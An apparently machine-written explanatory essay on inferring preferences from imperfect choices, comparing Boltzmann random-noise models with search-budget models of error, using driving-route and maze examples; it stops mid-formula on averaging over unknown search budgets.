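# Human choice errors as limited search or random noise, and what each implies about preferences

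## Reading preferences from imperfect choices

Preference inference means working out what people want from what they do. Economists, psychologists and computer scientists all do this, and it is difficult because people often fail to choose what they would prefer on full reflection. Inferring preferences from choices therefore also requires a theory of how choices go wrong. The standard theory treats mistakes as random noise around a person's true values. Rival models attribute them to search that stopped too soon, for example after the person had looked too few steps ahead or considered too few options.

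Suppose a woman drives home from work along the main road, which takes 17 minutes, although turning left at the first junction and taking the back streets would take 12. She may like the main road because it is wide and well lit, she may have meant to turn left and missed the turn, or she may never have worked out where the left turn leads. An observer would see her drive straight on in all three cases.

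The designers of a navigation app have to decide why a user takes the main road. If she likes it, the app should keep sending her that way. If she missed the turn, an earlier announcement would help. If she has never worked out where the back streets lead, she needs to see them on the map once. Having the app repeat her past choices would not be neutral, because it would assume she wants the main road.

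Real drivers' preferences are also hard to infer from their choices. Lima, Stanojevic and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding individual routing behaviour*, followed 526 private cars for 18 months and compared their routes with the suggestions of a popular online routing service. In about 53% of cases, the driver's favourite route for a regular journey was not the service's top suggestion, and for about 34% of regular journeys, none of the driver's routes matched any suggestion. The service ranks routes using its own traffic model, so some of these drivers may have known a better route. Others may have been dropping off a passenger, avoiding an unpleasant area or misjudging the time, and GPS traces do not show which. Drivers who had made a journey more than 20 times tended to have one dominant route, but they may have used it because they preferred it or because they had stopped looking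 for alternatives.

An experimenter can remove some of the ambiguity by setting the goal. In *Wayfinding in pairs*, participants were told to minimise both time and distance, yet the shortest routes were not the most popular. This makes a preference for longer routes a weaker explanation, though someone unsure of the streets may have good reason to avoid a route with many unmarked turns.

### Reward, value and planner

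The usual vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to collect reward. A *state* is the situation in which someone chooses, such as the car being at the first junction. An *action* is something she can do there, such as turning left or going straight on. The *reward*, which economists call utility, is a number that represents how much she wants an outcome. If she cares only about time, every minute of driving has a reward of −1. If she also likes the main road, driving on it adds a bonus. Her *policy* is the rule that gives, for each state, the action she takes or the probability of each action she might take.

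The reward of the next stretch of road is a poor guide at the junction. Say the left turn means three minutes at a traffic light and then nine minutes of clear streets, while going straight on means one quick minute and then sixteen slow ones. What matters is the total, and the name for the total is the long-run action value, or *Q-value*. Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, define it by a recursion:

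Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + E[ max over a′ of Q(s′, a′) ]

Here R(s, a) is the reward of taking action a in state s, s′ is the next state, and E averages over chance events such as traffic. The "max" means that the driver acts as well as possible from then on. For a driver who cares only about time, turning left has a Q-value of −3 − 9 = −12, and going straight on has a Q-value of −1 − 16 = −17. Turning left is five minutes faster overall but two minutes slower over the first stretch. A driver who compares only the first stretch therefore goes straight on, even though she only wants to get home quickly.

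Something must therefore link what a person wants to what she does. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) calls this link the *planner*, a function that takes a reward and returns a policy, and that contains all of a person's rationality, irrationality and bias. One planner computes the Q-values and always picks the action with the largest. Another does the same but occasionally slips, and a third considers only the first stretch of road. Given the same reward, these planners produce different policies. More awkwardly, different rewards can produce the same policy when combined with different planners. For example, a driver who plans perfectly and likes the main road may take the same route home as a short-sighted driver who hates wasting time.

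The same problem arises with language models. Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, studied language models playing games in which private and shared interests conflict. They estimated each model's preferences together with its decision process, including how often it looks only one step ahead, because an analyst who assumes perfect maximisation risks mistaking reasoning errors for preferences. The joint estimate predicted unseen choices better than a benchmark that assumed optimal planning.

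### From a choice to a reward

*Inverse reinforcement learning* means inferring a reward function from observed behaviour. Rudolf Kálmán proposed the problem in 1964 under the name inverse optimal control, according to *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023). Inverse reinforcement learning roughly corresponds to what economists call revealed preference (*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, 2022).

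The procedure goes as follows. Propose a reward. Run the planner on it to get a policy. For each observed choice, read off the probability which that policy gives to the action the person took, and multiply these probabilities together. The product is the *likelihood* of the behaviour under the proposed reward. Then do the same for other rewards, and favour those with a high likelihood. In the Bayesian version the analyst also starts with a prior, P(R), which states how plausible each reward was before any observation:

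P(R | choices) ∝ P(R) × P(a₁ | s₁, R) × P(a₂ | s₂, R) × …

Many practical systems drop the prior and keep the single reward with the highest likelihood, because this scales better to large problems (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022, *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*). With or without the prior, the planner produces every other factor in the formula, so the formula compares the reward with the behaviour only through the planner.

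The route example shows how much this matters. Suppose two candidate rewards are equally likely at first. Under one, the driver cares only about time, and under the other, she likes the main road enough to give up more than five minutes for it. We then see her go straight on.

| Planner the analyst assumes | Chance of going straight on if only time matters | Chance of going straight on if she prefers the main road | Belief that she prefers it after 1 trip | After 5 such trips |
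|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always takes the highest Q-value | 0 | 1 | 100% | 100% |
| Same, but slips one time in ten | 0.1 | 0.9 | 90% | over 99.99% |
| Compares only the first stretch of road | 1 | 1 | 50% | 50% |

If the planner sometimes slips at random, five identical trips leave almost no doubt about her preference, because five slips in a row would be very unlikely. If she is short-sighted, the same trips give no information about her preference, even if she makes five hundred of them.

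An analyst who does not know the planner can spread belief over several and infer planner and reward together. That moves the assumption without removing it. The likelihood of a policy π given a reward becomes an average over planners, P(π | R) = Σ P(π | R, p) P(p), and Armstrong and Mindermann observe that it has no value until somebody supplies P(p), the prior weight on each planner p. (They also prove that behaviour alone, in any quantity, cannot fix both planner and reward.)

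Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, give an example of such a joint inference. Alice sets out for a vegetarian café, but her path passes a donut shop, and she gives in when the donuts are close. The paper's model allows for agents who overweight immediate rewards. In one set of three trips, the agent ends up with donuts twice and at the café once, and the model still gives a probability of 0.59 that the agent prefers the café. A model without temptation infers that the agent prefers donuts and attributes one of the trips to noise. Evans and colleagues also asked 120 people to explain trips like Alice's, with earlier trips showing a taste for the café. The participants also rated giving in to temptation as the best explanation, so people evidently make their own assumptions about how others plan.

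Choosing the planner that best predicts behaviour helps less than one would hope. Steinhardt and Evans, writing on the AI Alignment Forum, imagine someone who spends 99 days on a boring task in order to reach an important goal on day 100. A system that assumes she enjoys boring tasks predicts her behaviour correctly 99% of the time, and one with the right goal but a slightly wrong model of her planning could easily do worse. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, calls the error model "the main affair" because a perfectly accurate model of behaviour is enough only to imitate a person, mistakes included. Doing better than the person requires distinguishing the behaviour to keep from the behaviour to discard, and only the error model specifies which is which.

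### Where the inference is used

The oldest use is learning from demonstrations, in which a system infers the reward people were pursuing when they performed a task. The largest published case is *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps*, in which engineers learned a reward for each stretch of road from users' recorded trips. With these rewards, the system reproduced a driver's entire route in about 50% of cases worldwide, against 43% for a hand-designed rule based on travel time and penalties. The planner randomises over a set number of upcoming steps and then follows the best path to the destination. The engineers treated that number as a way of trading accuracy against computation. No setting allows for a driver overlooking a street, so when real drivers do, the fitted model can only represent this as dislike or noise.

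That matters little for predicting routes but more for improving on them. *The principles of pedestrian route choice* raises the same doubt about models of walkers, which assume that people compare all the alternative routes in their heads and choose the best one.

Most people now encounter preference inference through language models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, annotators see two answers to a prompt and pick the better one. A *reward model* learns to give higher scores to the answers they pick, and the language model then trains to score well. Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, treat this as ordinary choice, with the prompt as the state, the answers as the possible actions, and the label as the human's choice. Developers like comparisons because people find them easier than scoring, and the labels can also come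 from other AI systems or automatic checkers, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes. It warns that the resulting score is a proxy, not an absolute measure of utility.

An annotator's planner is the way she reads and checks answers. If she wants correct answers but skims, and so picks a fluent answer with a mistake on its second page, she is like the driver who never traced the back streets. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, object that the standard method assumes one fixed level of random unreliability for every comparison, whereas people err in the same direction. Their example is the Linda problem, in which most people judge a woman more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller, even though every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Adding annotators will not average out such an error. They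 propose having a language model estimate how likely each label is to reflect a bias, and giving suspect labels less weight. In tests on training data with mostly biased labels, models trained this way chose the biased answer less often.

An assistive system has to infer what someone is trying to do while there is still time to help. Hong and colleagues mention a person steering a robot arm with unfamiliar controls, whose clumsy movements lead the robot to infer the wrong goal. *Where Do You Think You're Going?* (Reddy, 2018) models such a user as acting sensibly on false beliefs about what the controls do. This approach inferred intentions more accurately in simulation and in a study with 12 participants. False beliefs are therefore another source of error, besides random noise and limited search.

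*Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets* (Jacob, Gupta and Andreas, 2023) gives an example closer to that of the driver. An agent in a maze goes to an orange star rather than a blue one when both are easy to find. In another maze, the path to the orange star is no harder to travel but is harder to find, and the agent goes to the blue star. A helper who concludes that the agent now prefers blue will help it reach the wrong star. A helper who knows how far the agent can search can say "move right" at the start and let the agent find the rest of the way. Abdel Sadek and colleagues expect the issue to grow with personal AI assistants, which will have to infer what people want in tasks they have not yet mastered.

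No planner an analyst assumes will exactly match the one that produced a person's choices. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) takes this mismatch, called misspecification, as given for human behaviour. Analysts therefore have to choose between imperfect models. The main candidates are the Boltzmann model, in which better options are more probable but never certain, and models with a search budget, which limits the computation a person spends before choosing. To choose between them, an analyst needs to know how their choice probabilities differ, whether those differences change the inferred preferences or only the account of the mistakes, and which model better fits what people do.

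## The Boltzmann model of choice as random error

The Boltzmann model turns the idea of random slips into a formula. A person chooses option a with probability

P(a) = exp(β v(a)) / Σ exp(β v(b))

where v(a) is the value of option a and the sum runs over every available option b. The *inverse temperature* β, which is zero or more, measures how consistently the person picks better options. Economists call the same formula the multinomial logit, and machine learning researchers call it softmax.

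A person choosing between options worth 1 and 2 picks the better one 73% of the time at β = 1, because e² / (e¹ + e²) = 0.73. At β = 3 they pick it 95% of the time, and at β = 0, 50%. Only the gap between the values matters, so options worth 101 and 102 give the same percentages. Mistakes that lose more value are also rarer. At β = 1, widening the gap from 1 to 5 cuts the error rate from 27% to under 1%.

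The driver whose left turn gets her home in 12 minutes instead of 17 misses the faster route one time in ten if β is 0.44 per minute. Measuring time in seconds would make the gap 60 times larger, and a β 60 times smaller would then give the same choices. Analysts can estimate only the product of β and the scale of the rewards from choice data, as Bierlaire explains in *Note on the scale parameter*, so they commonly set β to 1 and estimate the other parameters. They therefore cannot tell from choices alone whether a driver has strong preferences and acts on them erratically or has mild preferences and acts on them steadily.

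### Comparisons, actions and whole routes

With only two options, the formula becomes the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for analysing paired comparisons:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β (v(A) − v(B))))

Developers use the Boltzmann model to train reward models from annotators' choices between two answers. If annotators pick answer A over answer B 73% of the time and β = 1, the reward model should score A one point above B. Developers thus use how often annotators disagree to estimate how much better one answer is.

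In a task with many steps, the analyst has to decide what the noise applies to. The driver might make a noisy choice at each junction, with v set to the Q-value of each turn, or she might make one noisy choice among whole routes. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) takes the second approach, so a route's probability is proportional to the exponential of its total reward.

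"Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning" derives the model from the principle of maximum entropy, not from a theory of mistakes. Suppose an analyst knows how many miles of motorway and how many left turns a driver's trips contain on average. Many probability distributions over routes would match those averages. Under the principle, the analyst picks the most spread-out one, which adds no preference beyond what the averages require. That distribution has the exponential form. The randomness therefore comes from the analyst avoiding further assumptions about the driver, although later users often read it as the driver's error.

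Applying noise to whole routes can give different choice probabilities from applying it at each junction. Ziebart and colleagues consider three equally good routes, two of which share their first stretch. With noise over whole routes, each has a probability of one third. With noise at each junction, using ordinary Q-values, the route that branches off alone gets 50% and the others get 25% each. Junction-level noise can even make the best route less likely than a slightly worse one. If the lone route takes 10 minutes and the other two take 9.9 and 10, at β = 1 the driver takes the lone route about 48% of the time and the fastest route about 28%.

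This difference comes more from the Q-values than from the timing of the noise. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) describes a version with noise at each action but with "soft" Q-values, which are higher when an action leaves several good options for later. At β = 1, this adds ln 2 to the value of the shared stretch, so each of the three equal routes again has a probability of one third. *Exploring Hierarchy-Aware Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Cundy and Filan, 2018) mentions a variant in which the values take account of the person's own future mistakes. A driver who chose this way would avoid routes on which a missed turn would make the trip much worse.

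The whole-route version has a more serious problem when outcomes depend on chance. Gleave and Toyer describe an agent that can reach a goal safely in two steps or try a shortcut that works half the time and otherwise brings a reward of −100. A simple extension of the whole-route formula treats the lucky outcome as something the agent can select for a penalty of only log 2. The formula can then predict that an impatient agent takes the shortcut, even though the safe path always has the higher expected reward. Applying the noise to actions avoids this because the agent can then select only its actions, not their outcomes.

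### Luce's axiom

Why use an exponential at all, when many other formulas would make better options more likely? In 1959 the psychologist R. Duncan Luce proposed a constraint on choice probabilities that goes most of the way. Alós-Ferrer and Mihm (2024), in *A Characterization of the Luce Choice Rule for an Arbitrary Collection*, state it for a menu M and any smaller menu M′ that still contains option a:

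P(a from M) = P(a from M′) × P(the choice from M falls in M′)

Dividing the equation for option a by the same equation for option b cancels the last factor, so the odds of a against b are the same in both menus. If someone picks tea over coffee two to one, offering juice as well may reduce both shares, but they should still pick tea twice as often as coffee. This property is called *independence of irrelevant alternatives*.

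Constant odds let us give each option a a single score w(a), its odds against a fixed reference option. The same scores work in every menu, and since the probabilities must add up to one, P(a) = w(a) / Σ w(b). Every positive number is the exponential of some real number, so we can write w(a) = exp(u(a)), which gives the Boltzmann formula.

So far, though, the exponential is only a relabelling. Luce's axiom does not guarantee that u has anything to do with minutes saved or any other independent measure of reward. For that, the odds must also depend only on the difference in value. Pitis (2026), in *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality*, gives the remaining step, which is an old one. Let ψ(d) be the odds in favour of an option that is better by d. Suppose a is better than b by 1, and b is better than c by 2. The odds of a against b, times the odds of b against c, must equal the odds of a against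 c, so ψ(1) × ψ(2) = ψ(3). In general,

ψ(d₁) × ψ(d₂) = ψ(d₁ + d₂)

The only increasing functions that turn sums into products in this way are exponentials, so ψ(d) = exp(βd) for some positive β.

Luce's argument needs a third option. With only two, there is no chain of odds to multiply, and many other S-shaped curves would satisfy the axiom equally well. Annotators usually compare language model answers two at a time, so, as Pitis points out, the argument does not require developers to use the Bradley–Terry curve.

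### Gumbel noise

The other classic derivation starts inside the person's head. In 1927 the psychologist L. L. Thurstone suggested that people perceive the value of each option with some random error and pick whichever seems best at that moment. The perceived value is U(a) = v(a) + ε(a). Thurstone gave the errors a normal distribution. Bierlaire, in *Derivation of the logit model*, instead uses independent errors that all follow the same extreme-value distribution, also called the Gumbel or double exponential distribution:

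P(ε ≤ x) = exp(−exp(−βx))

It resembles a bell curve with a longer tail on the right. To find how often option a wins, take the probability density that a's perceived value is exactly x while every rival's is below x. Multiplying the rivals' probabilities together adds up their exponentials, and the result is

β exp(−β(x − v(a))) × exp(−S exp(−βx)), where S = Σ exp(β v(b))

Integrating over all x gives exp(β v(a)) / S, which is the Boltzmann formula again. Here a large β means the perception errors are small. At β = 1 their standard deviation is about 1.28, large enough that a person choosing between two options one unit apart picks the worse one 27% of the time.

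Luce had already noticed that for pairs of options, Thurstone's normal errors give almost the same predictions as Gumbel errors. Yellott (1977), in *The relationship between Luce's Choice Axiom, Thurstone's Theory of Comparative Judgment*, proved that once people also choose among three options, Gumbel errors are the only independent, identically distributed ones that satisfy Luce's axiom exactly. Yellott also found that the errors must be Gumbel under a milder condition, that the chance of choosing each kind of option stays the same when every option is copied any equal number of times. For example, someone choosing among coffee, tea and milk should be as likely to choose coffee from ten identical cups of each as from one cup of each.

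The mathematics does not require ε to be a mistake. If the driver takes the main road on days when she needs bread, because it passes a bakery, ε is part of what she wants. An analyst who has no data on bread will see the same scatter as if the driver had made mistakes. Even if ε is a mistake, the analyst cannot tell from the choices alone whether it is *computational noise*, which arises while the driver works out the values, or *selection noise*, which arises when she acts on them. The formula can also be derived from a penalty on processing information, which connects it to limited computation.

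### Pitis's axioms for artificial agents

Pitis published a new derivation in July 2026. Luce wanted to describe how people choose, whereas Pitis asks how a designer should make an artificial agent choose.

Random choice looks wasteful from the standpoint of expected utility theory, which values a lottery at the average of its prizes. An agent that takes an option worth 2 with probability 73% and one worth 1 otherwise gets 1.73 on average, and it could have had 2. Pitis replies that this averaging rule suits chance events in the environment but not the points at which the agent itself chooses, and gives each its own axioms:

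- The agent's preferences over fixed plans follow expected utility theory and stay consistent over time.
- The odds between two actions depend only on the difference in their values. The probability of an action depends only on how much value the menu would lose without it.
- A better action always has a higher probability than a worse one, and improving an action never lowers the value of the menu.

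Pitis proves that, with at least three actions, an agent satisfies these conditions exactly when it follows the Boltzmann formula for some positive β and values a menu at (1/β) ln Σ exp(β v(b)). At β = 1, the menu with values 1 and 2 is worth 2.31, which is more than the average value of the agent's choices, 1.73, and more than the better option alone. Pitis interprets the 0.58 above the average as the value of being able to choose. Removing the worse option would lower the menu's value by 0.31, and 1 − exp(−0.31) is 27%, the probability of choosing that option.

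A designer who accepts the axioms thus has a reason beyond convenience to use softmax, and can add or remove actions without recalibrating the agent's preferences between the rest. The axioms do not determine β. Pitis also acknowledges that the theorem is only as compelling as its axioms, and that it depends heavily on the condition linking probability to the loss of value, which is strong.

A proof that a well-designed agent should keep its odds constant is not evidence that people do. But Pitis does offer a test that can be applied to human choices, which is to check whether the odds between two options change when other options are added or removed.

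### Where the formula fails

People often fail that test. The economist Gérard Debreu raised the problem in 1960, and it later became known as the red bus/blue bus paradox. Suppose a commuter finds the car and the bus equally good and takes each half the time. The bus company then paints some of its buses red and leaves the rest blue. The Boltzmann formula now has three equally good options and cuts the car's share to one third, although the paint gives the commuter no reason to drive less. The Gumbel derivation assumes that the options' errors are independent, but whatever makes the red bus attractive on a given morning also makes the blue bus attractive. *Conditional Logit Models* (University of Chicago, 2023) makes the same point. The problem arises only when some options are copied more than others, so it does not affect Yellott's cups, where every option is copied equally.

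Bobu, Scobee and colleagues (2020) tested this in *LESS is More* with paths across a grid. In one group, people could go around an obstacle to the left or to the right, and 47.5% went left. A second group saw the same two paths, plus two more on the right that closely resembled the original right-hand path. The Boltzmann model, based on the first group's choices, predicts that 23% of the second group will go left, but 41% did. Bobu and colleagues' own model, which gives less weight to paths that resemble others, predicted 47.5%. The second group had only 37 people, so the extra paths may have had a small effect, but the result is far from the Boltzmann prediction.

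Duplicates also distort inferred preferences. Suppose the driver finds the main road and the back streets equally good and splits her trips evenly between them, but the map lists three nearly identical routes through the back streets. An analyst who applies the formula to whole routes expects her to take the main road only 25% of the time. To explain the actual 50%, the analyst must add a bonus for the main road worth two and a half minutes of driving (at β = 0.44 per minute), even though she doesn't prefer it. A model with noise at each junction would avoid this error if all three routes began with the same left turn, but not if they split at the first junction. Pitis gives a similar example in which a language model chooses among eleven equally good answers, ten of which paraphrase each other. The paraphrases together get about 91% of the probability.

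One remedy is the *nested logit* model, which groups similar options, so that the commuter first chooses between car and bus and then between bus colours. Bierlaire, in *Nested logit*, shows that this can bring the car's share back to one half. But the analyst must decide which options belong together, and may miss similarities that people see.

Regrouping the options does not help when one problem is harder than another. Almost everyone offered a choice between £408 and £407 takes the £408. If the choice is instead between 17 × 24 pounds and £407, with five seconds to decide, many people will get it wrong, even though 17 × 24 is 408. At a fixed β, the Boltzmann model gives both problems the same error rate. Jacob and colleagues make the general objection that, in this model, the probability of an action depends on its true value and not on how much work it takes to find that value. They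 mention models that let β vary with the situation, which could fit both error rates, but the analyst would then need an account of what makes a situation hard, which is not part of the formula.

The last difficulty is with errors that always go the same way. For any β above zero, the better of two options is always more likely, which is Pitis's third condition. But the driver who compares only the first stretch of road drives straight on every day. If she cares only about time, the Boltzmann model gives each of those choices a probability below 50% for any such β. As with the planner that slips one time in ten, an observer using the model would therefore infer that she likes the main road, and would become more confident with more trips.

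Options that people never think of have the same effect. Cundy and Filan describe someone who crosses a city by taxi or on foot and never considers borrowing a friend's bicycle, which might be fastest. An analyst who lists the bicycle among the options will be inclined to conclude that this person likes sitting in taxis.

### Why analysts keep using it

Researchers still use the formula despite these objections, partly because it is easy to work with. It has one parameter, or none once β is set to 1. In settings without chance events, Ziebart and colleagues' fitting problem has no false peaks, so a simple hill-climbing method finds the best reward weights. At each step, the method compares the real trips with the predicted trips on every feature, such as miles of motorway, and adjusts the weights to shrink the differences.

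The Boltzmann model also allows for mistakes, because it gives every action some probability. Gleave and Toyer consider this important for modelling humans, who so often deviate from the optimum. A model that assumes perfect planning would rule out a driver's true reward after a single missed turn. The constant odds that cause the bus paradox are also useful for predicting demand. An economist can estimate how much buyers care about price and quality from the products now on sale, then predict the market share of a product that does not exist yet.

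The Boltzmann model has a long record of applications. Alós-Ferrer and Mihm note that every logistic regression on choice data relies on it implicitly, and that psychologists and neuroscientists use it routinely. Cundy and Filan cite its use in explaining how people bet and where they look in advertisements. Bobu and colleagues criticize the model but credit it with great successes in robotics. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) still presents the maximum entropy method and its exponential distribution over trajectories.

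Most of the evidence for the Boltzmann model concerns prediction, and a model can predict well while misdescribing the errors. Ziebart and colleagues trained their model on trips by 25 Pittsburgh taxi drivers and used it to predict 7,403 further trips. On average, the predicted route matched 78.8% of the distance the driver covered, against 77.3% for a model with noise at each junction and 72.4% for a rule that always picks the fastest route. Learning the drivers' preferences helped more than the choice between the two kinds of noise. But taxi drivers know their city, and the researchers restricted the model to reasonably good routes, so the test provides little evidence about errors caused by overlooked streets or shortsighted planning.

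The Boltzmann model is most credible when the options are few, distinct and equally easy to judge, as when someone chooses between two short answers or three flavours of ice cream. Much of the remaining error may well come from inattention or passing mood. In an unfamiliar city or a game of chess, a person can miss the best option because finding it takes too much work, and the size of that error depends on how the person searches as well as on the values of the options.

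## Search-budget models of error

Search-budget models place the error in the search that comes before the choice. The person knows what she wants and picks the best option she has found, but she stops searching before she has worked out all the consequences of each option. A full search is often impossible. *Bonsai Trees in Your Head* (Huys, Eshel and colleagues, 2012) gives the example of chess, where each player has about thirty moves to choose from at every turn. Checking every possible sequence three moves ahead means going through 27,000 sequences, and checking six moves ahead means going through 729 million.

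### Depth, positions and options

The simplest budget is *planning depth*, the number of steps ahead a person evaluates. A driver who compares routes only by their first stretch of road has a depth of one.

A budget can also limit the number of positions a person examines, however many moves ahead they are. She can use it to follow one line a long way or to check many lines briefly. If every position offers two moves, examining every position up to three steps ahead means examining 2 + 4 + 8 = 14 positions. Looking six steps ahead means examining 126, so doubling the depth requires nine times the work.

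*Disentangling the Component Processes in Complex Planning Impairments Following Ventromedial Prefrontal Lesions* (Holton, van Opheusden and colleagues, 2025) describes a model of people playing four-in-a-row in which the simulated player stops with a fixed probability after each round of search. Halving that probability roughly doubles one budget, the number of rounds, but adds only a small, roughly constant amount to the other, the depth.

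Someone limited to examining a few positions can do worse by trying to look further ahead. *Depth or Description?* (2026) reports this for programs that decide which piece of information to acquire next. Each program could examine at most 4,096 transitions between positions per decision. On one task, a program set to look three steps ahead scored 38 points below one set to look two steps ahead. The three-step program fell back on its one-step answer whenever it reached the limit before completing any three-step plan. The remedy was *iterative deepening*, in which the program finishes the two-step search first and keeps that answer in case the deeper search doesn't finish.

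The last budget is the number of options a person considers. These options make up her *consideration set*. The traveller who never thinks of borrowing a friend's bicycle has a consideration set of two, taxi and walking. Even if she plans both trips in full detail, she will miss the bicycle, which is the fastest way across the city.

### A worked example

Suppose going left gives a person a reward of 2 immediately and nothing afterwards. Going right gives her nothing until step three, when she gets 5. She doesn't mind waiting, so going right is better for her by 3.

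If she looks one or two steps ahead, she compares 2 with 0 and goes left, but if she looks three steps ahead, she compares 2 with 5 and goes right. If her depth varies between decisions and reaches three in 20% of them, she goes right 20% of the time, even though she never picks at random among the values she has computed. The Boltzmann model cannot produce that figure from the true values, because it gives the better option a probability of at least 50% at any β.

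This calculation assumes that she treats everything beyond the end of her search as worth nothing. But people usually have some idea of what lies ahead. A chess player, for example, can see that a position looks strong without knowing how the game will go on. Search-budget models represent this with a *heuristic value*, a quick estimate of how good a position is where the search stops.

The estimate can matter as much as the search depth. The person might look one step ahead in 50% of her decisions, two steps in 30% and three steps in 20%.

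| Her estimate of what lies beyond her search | Choice at depth 1 | Choice at depth 2 | Choice at depth 3 | Share of decisions going right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0 | Left | Left | Right | 20% |
| 4 if the payment is one step away, otherwise 0 | Left | Right | Right | 50% |
| 4 anywhere on the right-hand path | Right | Right | Right | 100% |

Her rewards and depths are the same in every row, so an analyst also needs to know the heuristic to predict her choices. A bad heuristic can itself cause mistakes. If she wrongly expects another 4 on the left, she will go left at depths one and two even with the estimate in the bottom row, because 2 + 4 is more than 4. She avoids this mistake only if she searches three steps ahead.

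At the other extreme, someone whose estimates were exactly right would never need to look more than one step ahead. *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games* (Collins, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) similarly models people playing an unfamiliar board game as looking only one step ahead. The simulated player scores each resulting board by how far the move advances its own line and blocks the opponent's. A version that searches about five steps ahead with a more sophisticated heuristic evaluates roughly 500 times as many boards.

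### Why limited depth is not discounting

Impatience could also explain why a person goes left. Economists describe impatience with a *discount factor* δ between 0 and 1, and multiply a reward k steps later by δᵏ. The 5 at step three comes two steps after the payment of 2 at step one, so it is worth 5δ² at step one. If δ = 0.6, that is 1.8, which is less than 2, so the impatient person goes left, as does a person who looks only two steps ahead.

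Raising the later payment distinguishes the two people. At 6, its discounted value is 2.16, and the impatient person switches to the right. The person with a search depth of two and a heuristic of zero would still go left if the payment were 6,000, because her search doesn't reach it. Telling her about the payment would change her choice, but it wouldn't affect the impatient person, who already knew about it.

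Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, prove that no discount factor can reproduce a cut-off. A limit of h steps gives every reward after step h a weight of exactly zero, while δᵏ is above zero for every k. Their own planner combines a cut-off with a discount factor of 0.99 per step. It explicitly adds up the discounted rewards for h steps, then uses a learned estimate of the rest. The proof covers the explicit sum, but a learned estimate can bring some of the later rewards back in, as the heuristic did in the table.

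The two ideas do meet in a model that Huys and colleagues fitted to people making sequences of two to eight moves. At each depth, the simulated person flips a biased coin to decide whether to look further, and assumes zero future earnings if she stops. Averaging over every possible pattern of stopping is impractical, so Huys and colleagues used an approximation, which *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* also presents. With stopping probability p,

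Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + (1 − p) × max over a′ of Q(s′, a′)

Each further step multiplies later rewards by 1 − p, so a reward k steps later has a weight of (1 − p)ᵏ. This is equivalent to discounting with δ = 1 − p, although the decision-maker is not impatient.

The approximation averages the values before the person chooses, which changes the prediction. In the example, suppose she stops with a probability of about 55% after each step, so she reaches depth three 20% of the time. If she chooses based on what she saw in each search, she goes right 20% of the time. If she acts on the averaged values, the right-hand path is worth 0.2 × 5 = 1, and she always goes left. With a payment of 15 instead of 5, the averaged value is 3 and she always goes right, but if she acts on each search separately, she still goes right only 20% of the time. Averaging the values for convenience can therefore turn a model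 of limited depth into a model of discounting.

### A planner that searches, acts and searches again

*Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) describes a planner that can examine only a limited number of positions. One test setting is a maze with locked doors, single-use keys and three coloured gems. The agent wants one of the gems, and an observer has to infer which.

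1. **The agent draws a budget.** It limits the number of positions the agent may explore before acting. The budget comes from a negative binomial distribution, which has a simple interpretation. After each position the agent carries on with probability q, and it gives up the r-th time it fails to carry on. With r = 2 and q = 0.95, values that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues used in their simulations, the average budget is 38 positions. Very short and very long searches are both unlikely.

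2. **It searches for a path.** The method is a variant of A*, a standard algorithm for finding routes. For each position it has reached, the algorithm adds the cost of getting there to a heuristic estimate of the remaining distance. The total, f, estimates the length of a whole route through that position. Ordinary A* always explores the position with the lowest f next. Here the choice is random, with probability proportional to exp(−f/τ), where τ sets the amount of noise.

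3. **It stops and keeps a partial plan.** When the budget runs out, the agent takes the path to the position it selected last. This is probably a promising position if the heuristic is informative and the noise is low, but it may be far from the gem.

4. **It carries out the plan without thinking further.** When it reaches the end of the plan, or finds itself somewhere the plan did not anticipate, it draws a new budget and searches again from there.

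The exponential in the second step has the same form as the Boltzmann formula, but it determines which position the agent considers next, and the agent then follows its plan exactly. Mistakes therefore occur in runs: five steps down a dead end may all result from one short search, whereas the usual Boltzmann model requires a separate error at each step. A few moves can thus be strong evidence for a particular plan and the goal behind it.

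The planner can also make irreversible mistakes. In one example, the agent wants the blue gem and uses its first key on a door that brings it closer, when it should have collected two other keys first. Without that key, the agent can no longer reach the gem. An observer who knows that the agent's search is limited can still conclude that it wanted the blue gem.

The heuristic is essential in such a maze. Some earlier models of short-sighted agents gave zero reward to everything beyond a fixed horizon. If the only reward is a gem twenty moves away, an agent with a horizon of five values every move at zero and has no reason to prefer one direction. An estimate of the distance to the gem gives the agent a reason to move toward it. The estimate can also mislead the agent, because moving closer to the gem wastes the key.

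The agent plans only a little at a time, so an observer testing a possible goal can do the same. The observer extends a hypothetical plan only when the agent reaches the end of that plan. Standard methods must solve the whole maze for every possible goal in advance.

### Averaging over unknown budgets

An observer normally has no record of how long someone searched. The latent inference budget model of Jacob and colleagues deals with this by treating the budget as a hidden quantity and averaging over it. Jacob and colleagues write the budget as β, but here b stands for the budget and β keeps its meaning as inverse temperature. For person i in state s,

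P(a | s) = Σ over b of pᵢ(b) × π(a | s, R, b)

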